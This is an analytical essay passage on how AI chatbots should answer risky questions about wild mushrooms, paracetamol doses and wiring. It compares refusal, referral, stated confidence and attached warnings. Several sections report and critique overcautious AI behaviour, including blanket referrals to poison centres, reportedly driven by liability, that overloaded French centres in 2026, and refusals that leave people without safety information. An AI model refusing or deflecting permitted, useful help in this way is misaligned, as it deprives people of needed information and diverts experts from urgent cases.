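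The same rule allows a much higher limit when giving no answer is dangerous. Suppose a man with epilepsy has missed a tablet, cannot reach a pharmacist, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous seizure if he gets no advice. An answer with a 1 in 5,000 chance of equal harm is safer for him, even though that is 20 times the forager's limit. A company that used one limit for every "dangerous topic" would get at least one of these cases wrong.

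### Withholding the verdict but not the topic

An AI system can refuse to call a mushroom edible and still discuss mushrooms. Refusing to discuss them at all leaves the person without information that could save a life, such as the fact that symptoms of death cap poisoning begin hours after the meal.

Official advice often gives safety information alongside its warnings and bans. ANSES tells people not to trust apps, but also warns that the death cap can be mistaken for a parasol mushroom, and that the olive-tree mushroom, which causes severe digestive trouble, can be mistaken for a chanterelle. It lists the symptoms that warrant an emergency call, gives the number of each poison centre and advises people to photograph their mushrooms before cooking them, so that doctors can choose the right treatment if someone falls ill. The Queensland Government accompanies its ban on do-it-yourself wiring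 with guidance on shocks and on what to do in an electrical emergency.

A chatbot could do the same. Shown a pale mushroom with white gills, it could decline to call it edible, name the death cap as a possibility, explain that feeling well for the first few hours doesn't mean the mushroom was safe, and tell the person to have the whole mushroom checked or throw it away. That check can wait until a pharmacist is available on Monday, but if the person has already eaten some, the chatbot should tell them to call a poison centre immediately.

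Naming the probable species is harder to fit into this policy, because many people will treat the name of an edible species as a verdict. In the safest version, the AI names the dangerous candidates and leaves out the edible one. This omission will frustrate experienced foragers, who may want the name to check in a field guide.

If a system calls some mushrooms poisonous and abstains on all the rest, people can learn something from the abstention. Suppose that 10 of every 100 mushrooms people photograph are toxic, and the system calls eight of them poisonous. It abstains on the other 92, of which two are toxic. For someone who gets no verdict, the chance that the mushroom is toxic has fallen from 10% to about 2%, and they may take this as good news. In one account of the Wuhan poisoning, the family seems to have interpreted an AI tool's silence this way. A system that only warns about poisonous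 mushrooms has to state that the lack of a warning does not make a mushroom safe, and even then a 2% risk is far too high if the species it misses are deadly.

### The overload of French poison centres

Referral works only if an expert is available to answer. In the summer and autumn of 2026, French poison centres reported a flood of calls, many about trivial exposures, and linked it to AI answers that had frightened people or given them the centres' number.

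France has eight such centres. The one in Paris normally handles about 40,000 cases a year, from a region that includes French Guiana and the Antilles. Its head, Jérôme Langrand, told Agence France-Presse that calls surged after 23 July, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results. The table also includes daily figures for Toulouse, from Korvaul, and for Marseille, from Antipov (2026), *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*.

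| Centre | Rise in calls, July and August 2026 | Other figures reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | not given | a rise of up to more than 100% since 23 July |
| Marseille | 78% | a recent rise of 140%; about 200 calls a day on average |
| Bordeaux | 51% | |
| Lyon | 33% | |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, compared with about 100 normally |

The widely repeated figure of 140% comes from Marseille alone. Katharina von Fabeck, who heads the Marseille centre, gave it as the recent level, while Korvaul treats it as a daily peak. The daily counts for Toulouse imply a larger rise, of 150% to 200%. This is consistent with the 22% reported for the summer only if most of the growth there came after August or if the two figures measure different things. Still, the reports consistently show a large rise in several cities.

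The subject of the calls is less certain. Staff describe people asking about a yoghurt one day past its date or a salad that had a slug in it. A junior doctor in Marseille gave French television the example of someone who finds an insect in a cabbage, removes it, then washes, cooks and eats the cabbage. These examples don't show what share of the extra calls was trivial.

The link to AI is an inference, though a reasonable one. Langrand estimates that people mention consulting Google or ChatGPT in at least half of calls, and some apologise for calling about something that seemed harmless to them until the AI answer scared them. If calls in Paris doubled, the extra calls make up half of the new total, so his estimate is about what one would expect if AI had produced all of them. But some of the people who consulted Google or ChatGPT would have phoned anyway, and people were searching Google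 for symptoms long before it showed AI summaries. The timing is better evidence, because the rise began when Google changed its search page, but if the centres compared the summer with the spring, some of the rise could be seasonal.

Mushroom poisonings can explain very little of the increase in calls. ANSES counted nearly 500 in September, or about two per centre per day, while Marseille was taking roughly 100 more calls a day than before.

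Belgium saw no such surge in 2025. Its poison centre handled 64,775 contacts that year, and Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) gives the increase in calls as 1.33%. The centre noticed calls that followed AI searches. Some were very relevant, some involved no risk of poisoning, and some came from people who wanted an expert to confirm what they had read. This suggests that AI referrals need not overwhelm a centre, though how much the comparison tells us about France depends on when Belgians began to see AI summaries in their search results.

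The French centres worry most that urgent calls will have to wait. Marseille has a single phone line, which hospital doctors also use when a comatose patient needs an antidote. Between 18:30 and 22:00 it receives 40 calls an hour, according to von Fabeck, and at night one person answers them all. If each call takes five minutes, 40 calls an hour would keep more than three people busy.

Waiting times also grow faster than the number of calls. In the simplest model of a queue, with one person answering and calls arriving at random, the average wait is

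*u* / (1 − *u*) × the average length of a call,

where *u* is the share of time that the person is busy. With five-minute calls, someone who is busy 40% of the time keeps callers waiting a little over three minutes on average. If the number of calls doubles, *u* rises to 80% and the average wait to 20 minutes. A modest number of questions about yoghurt can therefore cause a long delay for a poisoned child, unless staff can tell which call to take first.

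Specialists fear that if people were told to call less, real poisonings would be missed, as Antipov reports. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, also cautions that the centres' complaint should not deter anyone who suspects a poisoning. One remedy under consideration is a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back in office hours. This would work for the yoghurt case, but someone who has taken too much paracetamol may feel nothing for a day, and someone who has eaten a death cap may feel well all evening. The message would need exceptions for both, and callers would have to listen long enough to hear them.

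Korvaul blames the flood of calls on developers who automatically send people to an emergency line to avoid legal liability. This is a guess about motives, but the incentive is real. A company may face a lawsuit if its chatbot wrongly tells a parent that a swallowed product is harmless, but it pays nothing if the parent makes a needless call. That call takes up the poison centre's time and keeps other callers waiting.

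### What people do after a refusal

The French calls show that many people follow a referral when they are frightened and the expert is a phone call away. But a forager with a full basket hopes to hear that he can eat his mushrooms, and the expert may not be reachable until Monday. The man in Nara couldn't find an available expert, so he asked an AI system and ate the mushrooms. This is only one case, and no AI system had refused him, but it shows that someone who can't reach an expert can turn to a worse adviser. Someone refused by one chatbot can also try another in seconds.

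Whether a refusal makes people safer depends on what they do instead. Let *e* be the number of deadly meals per 100 people who follow the tool's verdicts, *g* the share who decide for themselves after a refusal, and *h* the number of deadly meals per 100 of those people. If everybody else throws the mushrooms away or finds a competent expert, refusing is safer whenever

*g* × *h* < *e*.

For the forager's tool, *e* is 1.4. If people deciding alone would eat five deadly meals per 100, refusal is safer as long as fewer than 28% of them ignore it. If they would eat only one per 100, refusal is safer even if they all ignore it, because they do better without the tool. With a much better tool, where *e* is 0.1 and *h* is still 5, refusal becomes more dangerous than answering once more than 2% of people decide for themselves. The case for refusing therefore weakens as tools improve, unless experts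 also become easier to reach.

People with the worst access to experts have the most to lose from a refusal. They include people who don't speak the local language, as many of the patients in the Californian outbreak may have found, and people who need help at night. In Quebec, callers who chose the public health line's option for adult influenza or gastroenteritis used to wait nearly an hour, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). After the health service let an AI system handle some of the calls that nurses used to answer, nurses became easier to reach and the wait fell to about 15 minutes.

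### How defenders of referral can reply

The simplest reply is that the French overload comes from referring people about the wrong things. Toulouse receives 400 to 500 calls a year about mushroom poisoning, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports that only 10% of those patients can stay at home, while 40% need to see a local doctor and 50% go to hospital, a fifth of them as serious cases needing urgent care. A system uses a poison centre well when it refers people who have eaten mushrooms they're unsure about, but it should respond differently to someone who found a slug in their salad.

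Defenders can also point out that throwing a mushroom away requires no expert. If the pharmacy is closed, the forager loses only his dinner, so poor access to experts is a weak reason for an AI system to call the mushroom edible. This argument fails for medicines, because a patient still has to decide whether to take tonight's tablet. It partly holds for wiring, since a kettle can wait but a heater in January may not be able to.

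Another reply is to pay for more experts. On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for an extra 2 million euros a year, or 250,000 euros per centre if shared equally. The ministry told Agence France-Presse it was studying solutions. Money would help, but two doctors had already left the Paris centre, and training replacements takes time.

The centres also want AI systems to stop recommending them automatically. French specialists wrote to the companies behind Google's search, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's models asking for better answers, and had received no reply by 26 November, according to Agence France-Presse. The Belgian centre launched a website in December 2025 to answer simple questions and relieve its phone line, but von Fabeck thinks it is too early to know whether it works.

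These remedies require somebody to give a worried person a verdict, such as that the yoghurt is fine. To spare poison centres unnecessary calls, AI systems must give that verdict when the danger is negligible and withhold it when the danger is real, so they have to tell the two apart. A rule based on the kind of hazard can settle many cases, by always sending questions about wild mushrooms and overdoses to an expert and never sending questions about day-old yoghurt. Other cases fall in between. If a child may have licked a dishwasher tablet, the right answer depends on how much the child swallowed, which the parent may not know.

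## Saying how sure the system is

A parent who can't tell how much dishwasher tablet a child swallowed could still use an honest estimate of the danger. Some researchers and AI companies think systems should share such estimates and say honestly how likely their answers are to be right, so that people can decide well.

Under the decision rule for lethal risks, a person weighs the chance of death against what he stands to gain and lose. A system may be able to estimate that chance, but it can't know how much a particular forager wants his dinner or fears death, so he has to judge that himself. Neither a bare verdict nor a refusal gives him the estimate he needs. The same estimate can also help people with different skills, since "probably a field mushroom" may persuade a beginner to leave the mushroom alone and an experienced forager to investigate further.

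The choice of which estimate to report is important, because the chance that an identification is correct is different from the chance that a meal is safe to eat.

### Researchers and company rules

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models need to signal their confidence for people to benefit from working with them and avoid harm. It cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT misidentified 67% of news articles but hedged only 7.5% of its replies. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for expressing doubt in everyday words such as "possible" and "likely", arguing that they are more natural than numerical scores.

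Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026). The document's standard for honesty includes "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" (quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*). This means confidence should match the evidence, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify which claim the confidence should be about.

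In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec, the rules for its models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The latest version, dated 29 October, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Another is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the argument for stating confidence. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

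In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Models were to consider how unsure they were and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. By default, they were to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. The October 2026 update dropped much of the detailed style guidance, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar overall.

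The 2025 edition also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before. A wrong answer to a quiz question is barely worse than no answer, but a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is edible may cause liver failure.

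Under the 2025 instructions, the danger determines when a model should express doubt, but phrases like "it might be" express only doubt about the answer. For example, "It might be a field mushroom" does not warn the reader that the alternative could kill him.

### Where a confidence comes from

Suppose an identification model, given a photograph of a pale mushroom, assigns a probability of 80% to the field mushroom, which is edible, and 6% to the death cap. It spreads the remaining 14% over a dozen other species, all harmless.

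In an app built to name species, these percentages usually come straight from the model's last step of calculation. The model computes a score *z* for every species on its list, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

probability of species *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole list. Only differences between scores matter. A lead of 2.6 points makes one species about 13 times as probable as another, which is roughly the field mushroom's lead over the death cap here. The probabilities add up to one even if the mushroom belongs to a species that isn't on the list, so an app that has never seen a certain toxic species can still give 80% to an edible one.

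A chatbot has no such list. It builds its reply from small pieces of text called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which can understate the model's confidence in the meaning. If the model gives 50% to "field mushroom" and 30% to "meadow mushroom", an American name for the same species, its confidence in the species is 80%, but the probability of its most likely wording is only 50%. Duan and colleagues explain that early methods often counted harmless variation in wording as doubt about meaning.

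Another method avoids this by asking the chatbot the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and grouping the replies that mean the same thing. If eight out of ten replies identify a field mushroom, whichever of its names they use, agreement is 80%. Ten replies take ten times as much computing as one, and if the chatbot mistakes a lookalike for a field mushroom every time, agreement will be 100% on the wrong answer.

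Sampling also tends to miss unlikely dangers. If each reply has a 6% chance of naming the death cap, there is about a 54% chance (0.94^10) that none of ten replies will name it. The developer would need 49 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the death cap at least once.

Asking the chatbot to state its confidence takes less computation. It might reply "80%", or choose a phrase from a scale running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". But the chatbot generates that "80%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between samples. The three methods can give three different figures for the same photograph.

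### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

A system can also report a set of possible species instead of a single name with a percentage. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true species at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. It works with almost any model, even one whose probabilities are badly wrong.

The developer first collects *n* photographs of mushrooms that experts have identified and that the model did not learn from. For each one, the developer computes a score that is high when the model gave the truth a low probability:

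*s* = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the true species).

If the developer accepts that the set will miss the truth in a share *α* of cases, the next step is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

Call that score *q*. For a new photograph, the set consists of every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. The guarantee is then

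P(the set contains the true species) ≥ 1 − *α*.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the *n* old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any position when all *n* + 1 scores are sorted. So the chance that it is among the *k* smallest is at least *k* / (*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*.

With 999 photographs and an *α* of 10%, *k* is 900. If the 900th score is 0.90, the set includes every species with a probability of at least 10%. For the pale mushroom, the set contains only the field mushroom. It leaves out the death cap even though the guarantee holds, because the method may miss the true species one time in ten, and those misses can be the deadly cases. If the developer lowers *α* to 1% and the 990th score is 0.97, the cut-off falls to 3% and the set includes the death cap.

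The guarantee requires a minimum amount of data, since *k* can't exceed *n*. For the set to leave out the correct species no more than once in 10,000 times, a developer needs at least 9,999 identified photographs. With fewer, the set has to include every species on the list.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Experts may have identified sharp pictures of whole mushrooms, while users send blurred pictures of caps in a basket. A wet autumn can also make death caps much more common than they were when the developer collected the data. In either case, the set may contain the correct answer much less often than promised, and nothing on the screen would show this.

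One partial remedy is to calibrate on death caps alone. With at least 999 photographs of them, the developer can choose a separate cut-off so that the set includes "death cap" for 99.9% of the death caps people photograph. This guarantee still holds if a wet autumn makes death caps more common, because it depends on how they look in the photographs and not on how many there are. It no longer holds if the pictures are blurred. The cut-off may also put "death cap" in the set for a great many harmless mushrooms, but that is a better mistake here than leaving it out for a real one.

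### Measuring calibration and training for it

Ulmer and colleagues express calibration as a formula. With *c* for the confidence in an answer, a calibrated system satisfies

P(the answer is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

for every value of *c*. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Say a system gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 60%, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

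A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80% has no calibration error. Researchers therefore also compute AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 100% for a system whose scores separate the two perfectly and 50% for one whose scores do no better than chance.

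Both measures usually cover only the answer the system gave, so they do not check the model's 6% estimate for the death cap. To check that estimate, a developer would have to gather photographs that the model gives about a 6% chance of showing a death cap and count how many do. Among 100 such photographs, chance alone could easily make the count two or ten instead of six. With 1,000, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

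Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In one approach, which Ulmer and colleagues trace to work from 2022, a model answers questions and gives a percentage for its confidence in each answer. It is then trained so that the percentages match how often it is right. Another approach, from the same year, trains a second model to predict whether the first will be right, and uses the prediction to steer the first towards confident or doubtful wording.

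Such training needs a penalty that is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If the model states a probability *c* that its answer is right, a common choice is −ln(*c*) when the answer is right and −ln(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. For answers that are right 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the model states 80%. It rises to 0.69 if the model states 50% and 0.93 if it states 99%. Rewarding the model for sounding sure when right, without penalising it for sounding sure when wrong, would push every stated figure towards 100%.

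Duan and colleagues left the model unchanged and worked out what its words mean. They compiled a table of 115 phrases with the probabilities people attach to them, such as 0.50 for "toss-up" and 0.99 for "definite". They found that models often use words like "possible" to express much more confidence than people do. They then used the same kind of penalty to fit a new probability to each phrase, based on how often a model's answers containing it are right. If answers with "likely" are right 60% of the time, then "likely" means about 60% for that model. For rare phrases, the method also uses evidence from phrases with similar meanings.

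An app could use the fitted table to replace a model's word with one readers will interpret correctly. Without that step, the table helps developers more than foragers, who see only the original word. Even a perfect translation would describe only how often the name is right.

### Four reports on one photograph

Any of four replies about the pale mushroom would be true. The first gives only the most likely name, "field mushroom". The second adds a probability: "80% sure this is a field mushroom". The third is a ranked list, with the field mushroom at 80%, the death cap at 6%, and then the harmless species. The fourth restates the death cap's 6% as "there is about a 1 in 17 chance that this is deadly".

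The name alone correctly gives the most probable species but hides all the doubt, and a forager would surely want to know that the mushroom could be a death cap. Leaving that out may even fail OpenAI's 2025 test of honesty, under which it was a form of lying to deliberately omit facts that would materially change the user's understanding.

He can infer from "80% sure" that there is a one in five chance of some other species, but not what the others might do to him. The figure could be just as accurate if every alternative were safe to eat. The man in Nara, who was choosing between the names of two edible species, had the same problem.

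The ranked list shows that the mushroom could be a death cap, but the reader has to notice that entry and know what it means. Someone who doesn't know the death cap's Latin name may dismiss *Amanita phalloides* at 6% as unlikely and unimportant. And if the other 14% had been split between two harmless species at 7% each, the death cap would have ranked fourth, and an app that shows only three names would have left it out.

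"About a 1 in 17 chance that this is deadly" is the only one of the four that a forager can compare directly with the risk he is willing to take. Few people would board a plane with that chance of a crash. Its wording needs some care, because a deadly species doesn't kill everyone who eats it. The chance that he dies is a sum over all the species the mushroom might be:

P(death) = Σ P(species) × P(death if he eats that species).

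With a fatality rate of 10% for the death cap and zero for the rest, the chance of death is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006, or about 1 in 170. That is still 600 times the 1 in 100,000 that the forager accepts. Many survivors will spend days in hospital, so "a 1 in 17 chance of a species that can kill you" is accurate and describes his risk fairly.

Confidence in the name and the chance of death can move independently, as four invented photographs show.

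| What the model gives | Confidence in the top name | Chance of a deadly species |
|---|---|---|
| 80% field mushroom, 6% death cap, 14% harmless species | 80% | 6% |
| 94% field mushroom, 6% death cap | 94% | 6% |
| 40%, 35% and 25% to three edible species | 40% | close to zero |
| 95% death cap, 5% field mushroom | 95% | 95% |

A system that based its caution on its confidence in the name would get the risks backwards, treating the three edible species as the most worrying case and the 94% field mushroom as one of the safest. General measures of doubt, such as how widely the sampled replies disagree, have the same flaw because they weight confusion between two edible species as heavily as confusion between an edible species and a lethal one.

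The answer should therefore depend mainly on the chance of death. For the pale mushroom, the reply should open with the 1 in 17 risk and the advice not to eat it. The name can follow for readers who want to investigate, although some will take it as final. The answer for the fourth photograph is even simpler, and the model's high confidence in the name is a good reason to state the answer bluntly.

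### Doubt about the user's situation

With medicines and wiring, much of the doubt is about the person's situation, and a percentage is a poor way to express it.

Suppose a woman asks at bedtime whether she can take two more paracetamol tablets. The system may be 99% sure of the adult limit, eight tablets in 24 hours. But if one in ten people who ask this question has already taken seven or more, "yes" will be wrong for about one in ten. A calibrated system could reply, "I'm 90% sure you can." That figure would be correct across everyone who asks, but each person's answer is either yes or no, depending on how many tablets they have taken in the past 24 hours. The woman may remember that number, but the system doesn't have it.

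The system should ask for that number, along with her other medicines and any condition that lowers her limit. If she has taken six tablets and nothing else containing paracetamol, two more bring her exactly to the limit. If she has taken eight, the system should say no. If it can't ask, it can state the condition, such as "only if you have taken six or fewer since this time yesterday", which is more useful than "90%". If she can't remember, asking won't remove the uncertainty, and the chance of an overdose should decide the answer, as it does with the mushroom.

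OpenAI handled a similar case well in its 2025 rules. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for. In the approved reply, the system says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. OpenAI rejected both a flat refusal and a guess that the pills look like ibuprofen. A guess labelled "60% sure" would be more honest than a bare one, but the system doesn't need to guess, because the user is holding the bottle.

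Wire colours depend on the situation in the same way. Suppose someone asks whether the black wire in a light fitting is the neutral, the wire that carries current back to the supply. Black normally marks the neutral in older British houses and a live wire in American ones. Even a model that can state both conventions correctly can't identify the wire without the house's location. The person can easily name the country, so asking for it is more useful than answering "50% sure".

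Asking questions removes less doubt about wiring than about tablets. A colour convention describes how an electrician should have connected the wire, but an earlier owner may have swapped two wires, and the person asking has no way of knowing. The system could be 99% sure of the convention for a 1960s house in Leeds while the chance that this particular black wire is live is much higher than 1%. The danger also depends on whether the power is off, which no one can tell from the colour. Only a test at the wire can settle whether it is live, so a test is needed even when the system's estimate is excellent.

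### False precision

Critics of stated confidence object that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) observes that when an apparent expert gives a probability, most people assume it came from a well-understood procedure, as with rain forecasts and surgery odds. He gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that the chance of losing everything is 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Ulmer and colleagues also caution that numbers from machines can imply unwarranted precision, and that people who are weak with numbers may misread them.

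The objection is right up to a point, because the model's 6% chance that the pale mushroom is a death cap could easily be wrong. If death caps were scarce in the pictures it learned from, the model will underestimate their chance in a year when they are plentiful. Suppose they are now three times as common, relative to the other species, as they were in those pictures. The odds for the same photograph then rise from 6 to 94 to 18 to 94, which is a chance of about 16%.

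Replacing the number with a word doesn't make the estimate more reliable. "Probably" is based on the same unreliable 80%, and it makes the error harder to notice. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that vague words have an advantage when nobody has a precise probability to give. A rough number can be vague too, however. They also report that listeners hear round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, so "1 in 17" is a bad choice. "Somewhere between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50" is clumsier but shows how uncertain the estimate is. If somebody has done the test, the system could also give the source of the figure, for example that about 6 in 100 test photographs like this one showed a deadly species. That would supply the procedure that Valentine's readers assume exists. Experiments would be needed to find out how readers respond to these wordings.

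More importantly, the forager doesn't need a precise number to decide. If the true chance of a death cap were 16%, he shouldn't eat the mushroom. Even if the model had overstated the danger a hundredfold and the true chance were 0.06%, his chance of dying would be 6 in 100,000, still six times his limit, so he shouldn't eat it.

A rough number can be good enough to warn people against eating something, but not to reassure them that it is safe, because a reassurance that is wrong by a factor of ten could be fatal. A developer can defend a warning of "roughly 1 in 20" with a few hundred test photographs, but needs about 30,000 to defend a verdict of "edible".

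## Answering with a warning attached

On a third view, the system should answer the question and state plainly what could go wrong and how to avoid it, because many people will eat the mushroom, take the tablets or wire the plug whatever a chatbot replies. The man in Nara would have learned from such a reply that a poisonous species resembles the edible ones.

Whether this is safer than a refusal depends on how many people heed the warning. Suppose a share *w* of readers throw their mushrooms away and the rest follow the tool's verdict. Answering with a warning is then safer than refusing whenever

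(1 − *w*) × *e* < *g* × *h*,

where *e* and *h* are again the deadly meals per 100 people who follow the tool and per 100 who decide for themselves, and *g* is the share who decide for themselves after a refusal. For the forager's tool, *e* is 1.4. If a fifth of the people it refused decided for themselves, at five deadly meals per 100, refusing would lead to one deadly meal per 100 people. The warning does better only if about 29% or more of readers heed it. With a tool that caused 0.1 deadly meals per 100, answering would be safer even if everybody ignored the warning.

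Attaching a warning to an answer suits medicines and wiring better than mushrooms. Someone who learns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol can still take tonight's tablets and skip the remedy, and someone who reads "unplug the kettle first" can still change the plug. But the only sure way to avoid eating a death cap is not to eat the mushroom, so anyone who follows that warning has no use for a verdict that the mushroom is edible. A company that means the warning might as well leave the verdict out. Doubao's reply had this problem, since it named an edible species and then advised against eating the mushroom if it was wild.

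### What a warning has to do

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues describe how a warning works or fails as a series of stages. In Wogalter (2002), a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to pay attention to it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated before acting on it. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), who used the model to organise research on workplace warnings, split attention into two parts. The warning must attract the reader's attention and then hold it long enough for the reader to take in the information.

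Because each stage depends on the one before, the losses multiply. Suppose 80% of readers notice a warning, 90% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it, and 70% of those care enough to act. Then about 40% of readers act on it (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Perfectly clear wording would raise that to about 45%. If only 20% notice the warning, at most 20% will act on it, however it is worded. These percentages are invented, but they show why rewriting a warning does little good when few readers notice it.

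Chatbots have particular trouble getting people to believe their warnings. Wogalter notes that past experience and the source's characteristics affect people's attitudes to a warning. A forager who has picked the same mushrooms for 20 years has a lot of experience that leads him to think they're safe. The chatbot also gives both the identification and the warning, so opening with a confident "This is a shaggy ink cap" gives him a reason to doubt the warning below it.

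A paracetamol warning that states the hazard, the consequence and how to avoid it might read: "Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Taking too much can destroy your liver, even if you feel well at first. Before you take these tablets, check the ingredients of everything you have taken since this time yesterday." The consequence gives people a reason to act, and the last sentence gives them something they can do in a minute. Fewer people would probably comply if it took a trip across town.

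Manufacturers also grade their warnings with a signal word at the top. In the United States, they generally follow ANSI Z535, a set of standards for safety signs and labels that defines each word by what happens if the reader doesn't avoid the hazard.

| Signal word | What happens if the reader does not avoid the hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Death or serious injury will result | Eating a mushroom that an expert has identified as a death cap |
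| Warning | Death or serious injury could result | Eating a pale wild mushroom that nobody has identified |
| Caution | Minor or moderate injury could result | Eating undercooked honey mushrooms, which Public Citizen notes often cause mild indigestion |
| Notice | Damage to property, but no injury | Leaving a mushroom cap on a good tablecloth to make a spore print |

The scale combines how bad the harm is with how likely it is, but it treats likelihood very roughly. "Could" covers both a 6% chance that a mushroom is a death cap and a one-in-a-million chance. Someone deciding whether to eat it therefore needs an estimate of the risk, not just a signal word. Signal words are better suited to getting a reader's attention, and they do that only if the system keeps the strongest ones for the worst hazards.

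A warning should also come before the step it concerns. If an instruction reads "Loosen the screws and pull out the old wires, making sure that the power is off first," someone who follows each phrase as he reads it may touch a live wire before he reaches the end of the sentence. When a system identifies a mushroom from a photograph, the warning should come before the mushroom's name. Chatbots often put their general cautions after all the steps.

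### Rewriting a disclaimer

In early 2024 OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, and Public Citizen tried several that offered to identify mushrooms. It showed one of them a photograph of chicken of the woods, an edible fungus that grows in brackets on trees, and asked whether this one was safe to eat. The specimen was too old. The chatbot recognised a bracket fungus but did not answer the question. It wrote that "consuming unidentified fungi can be dangerous" because some contain toxic compounds, added that a mistake with a lookalike could be fatal, and recommended consulting local mycologists.

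Public Citizen thought the wording was almost exactly right. It is much better than "AI can make mistakes", and all of it is true. But the same text would fit any fungus. It doesn't name any dangerous species, and it mentions the possibility of death only in the second paragraph. It also gives no instructions for a reader who has already eaten the mushroom and feels fine.

Suppose the photograph had instead shown a pale mushroom with white gills. A proper warning might read:

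> WARNING: Do not eat this mushroom. It could be a death cap, which can destroy your liver and kill you, and cooking does not make it safe. Throw it away, or have an expert examine the whole mushroom, including the base of the stem. If anyone has already eaten some, call a poison centre now, even if they feel well, because symptoms often take more than six hours to appear.

This warning is shorter than the original disclaimer but gives the reader more usable information. However, it would have been wrong for the photograph that Public Citizen sent, because chicken of the woods looks nothing like a death cap. To write a specific warning, a system has to work out which dangerous species the picture might show. It can attach a disclaimer without knowing anything about the picture, which makes disclaimers easy for developers to add but limits their usefulness to foragers.

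Cautious wording also cannot correct a false statement next to it. Public Citizen sent another of the chatbots a close-up of a deadly galerina, a small brown mushroom with the same type of toxin as the death cap. The chatbot wrongly described the gills as separate from the stem and reported no ring around the stem. A beginner who believed this could have ruled out the galerina and settled on the edible deer mushroom. A warning to check for a ring would have done little good, because the chatbot had just reported that there wasn't one. The underlying models have changed a great deal since those tests, but any model that made the same mistake would create the same problem.

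### Why safety engineers put warnings last

Safety engineers use the hierarchy of controls to rank ways of dealing with a hazard. The best option is to remove the hazard, the next is to guard people against it, and the last is to warn them. A longer version, common in workplaces, adds replacing the hazard with something safer, and ranks protective equipment such as gloves below warnings and training. Conzola and Wogalter, who study warnings, likewise call them only "one of several hazard control methods".

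The ranking reflects how much each method relies on people. A plug moulded onto its lead at the factory leaves no wires for a householder to mix up. A residual current device, which cuts the power when current leaks to earth, guards even somebody who is tired, can't read or thinks he knows better. A warning protects someone only if it gets through every stage of Wogalter's model.

A chatbot only produces words, so it can't remove a death cap from a wood or fit a guard to a socket, but it can direct people to safer options. It can suggest replacing the whole lead with one that has a moulded plug, or buying mushrooms from a shop. It can advise a patient on weekly methotrexate to ask the pharmacist to set out each dose separately. People who take that advice no longer depend on remembering a warning.

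The company behind the chatbot has even less of an excuse for relying on a warning, because its product creates the hazard of a false verdict, and the company can remove that hazard. Public Citizen argues that apps should never attach an edibility rating to an AI identification. Engineers would call that eliminating the hazard, while abstaining when in doubt would be a guard. An engineer might reasonably ask why the company warns about its verdicts when it could stop calling mushrooms edible.

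That argument is much weaker for medicines, because some people need correct advice about doses. The hierarchy ranks methods by reliability and doesn't account for what people lose when a designer eliminates something useful.

### How disclaimers disappeared from medical answers

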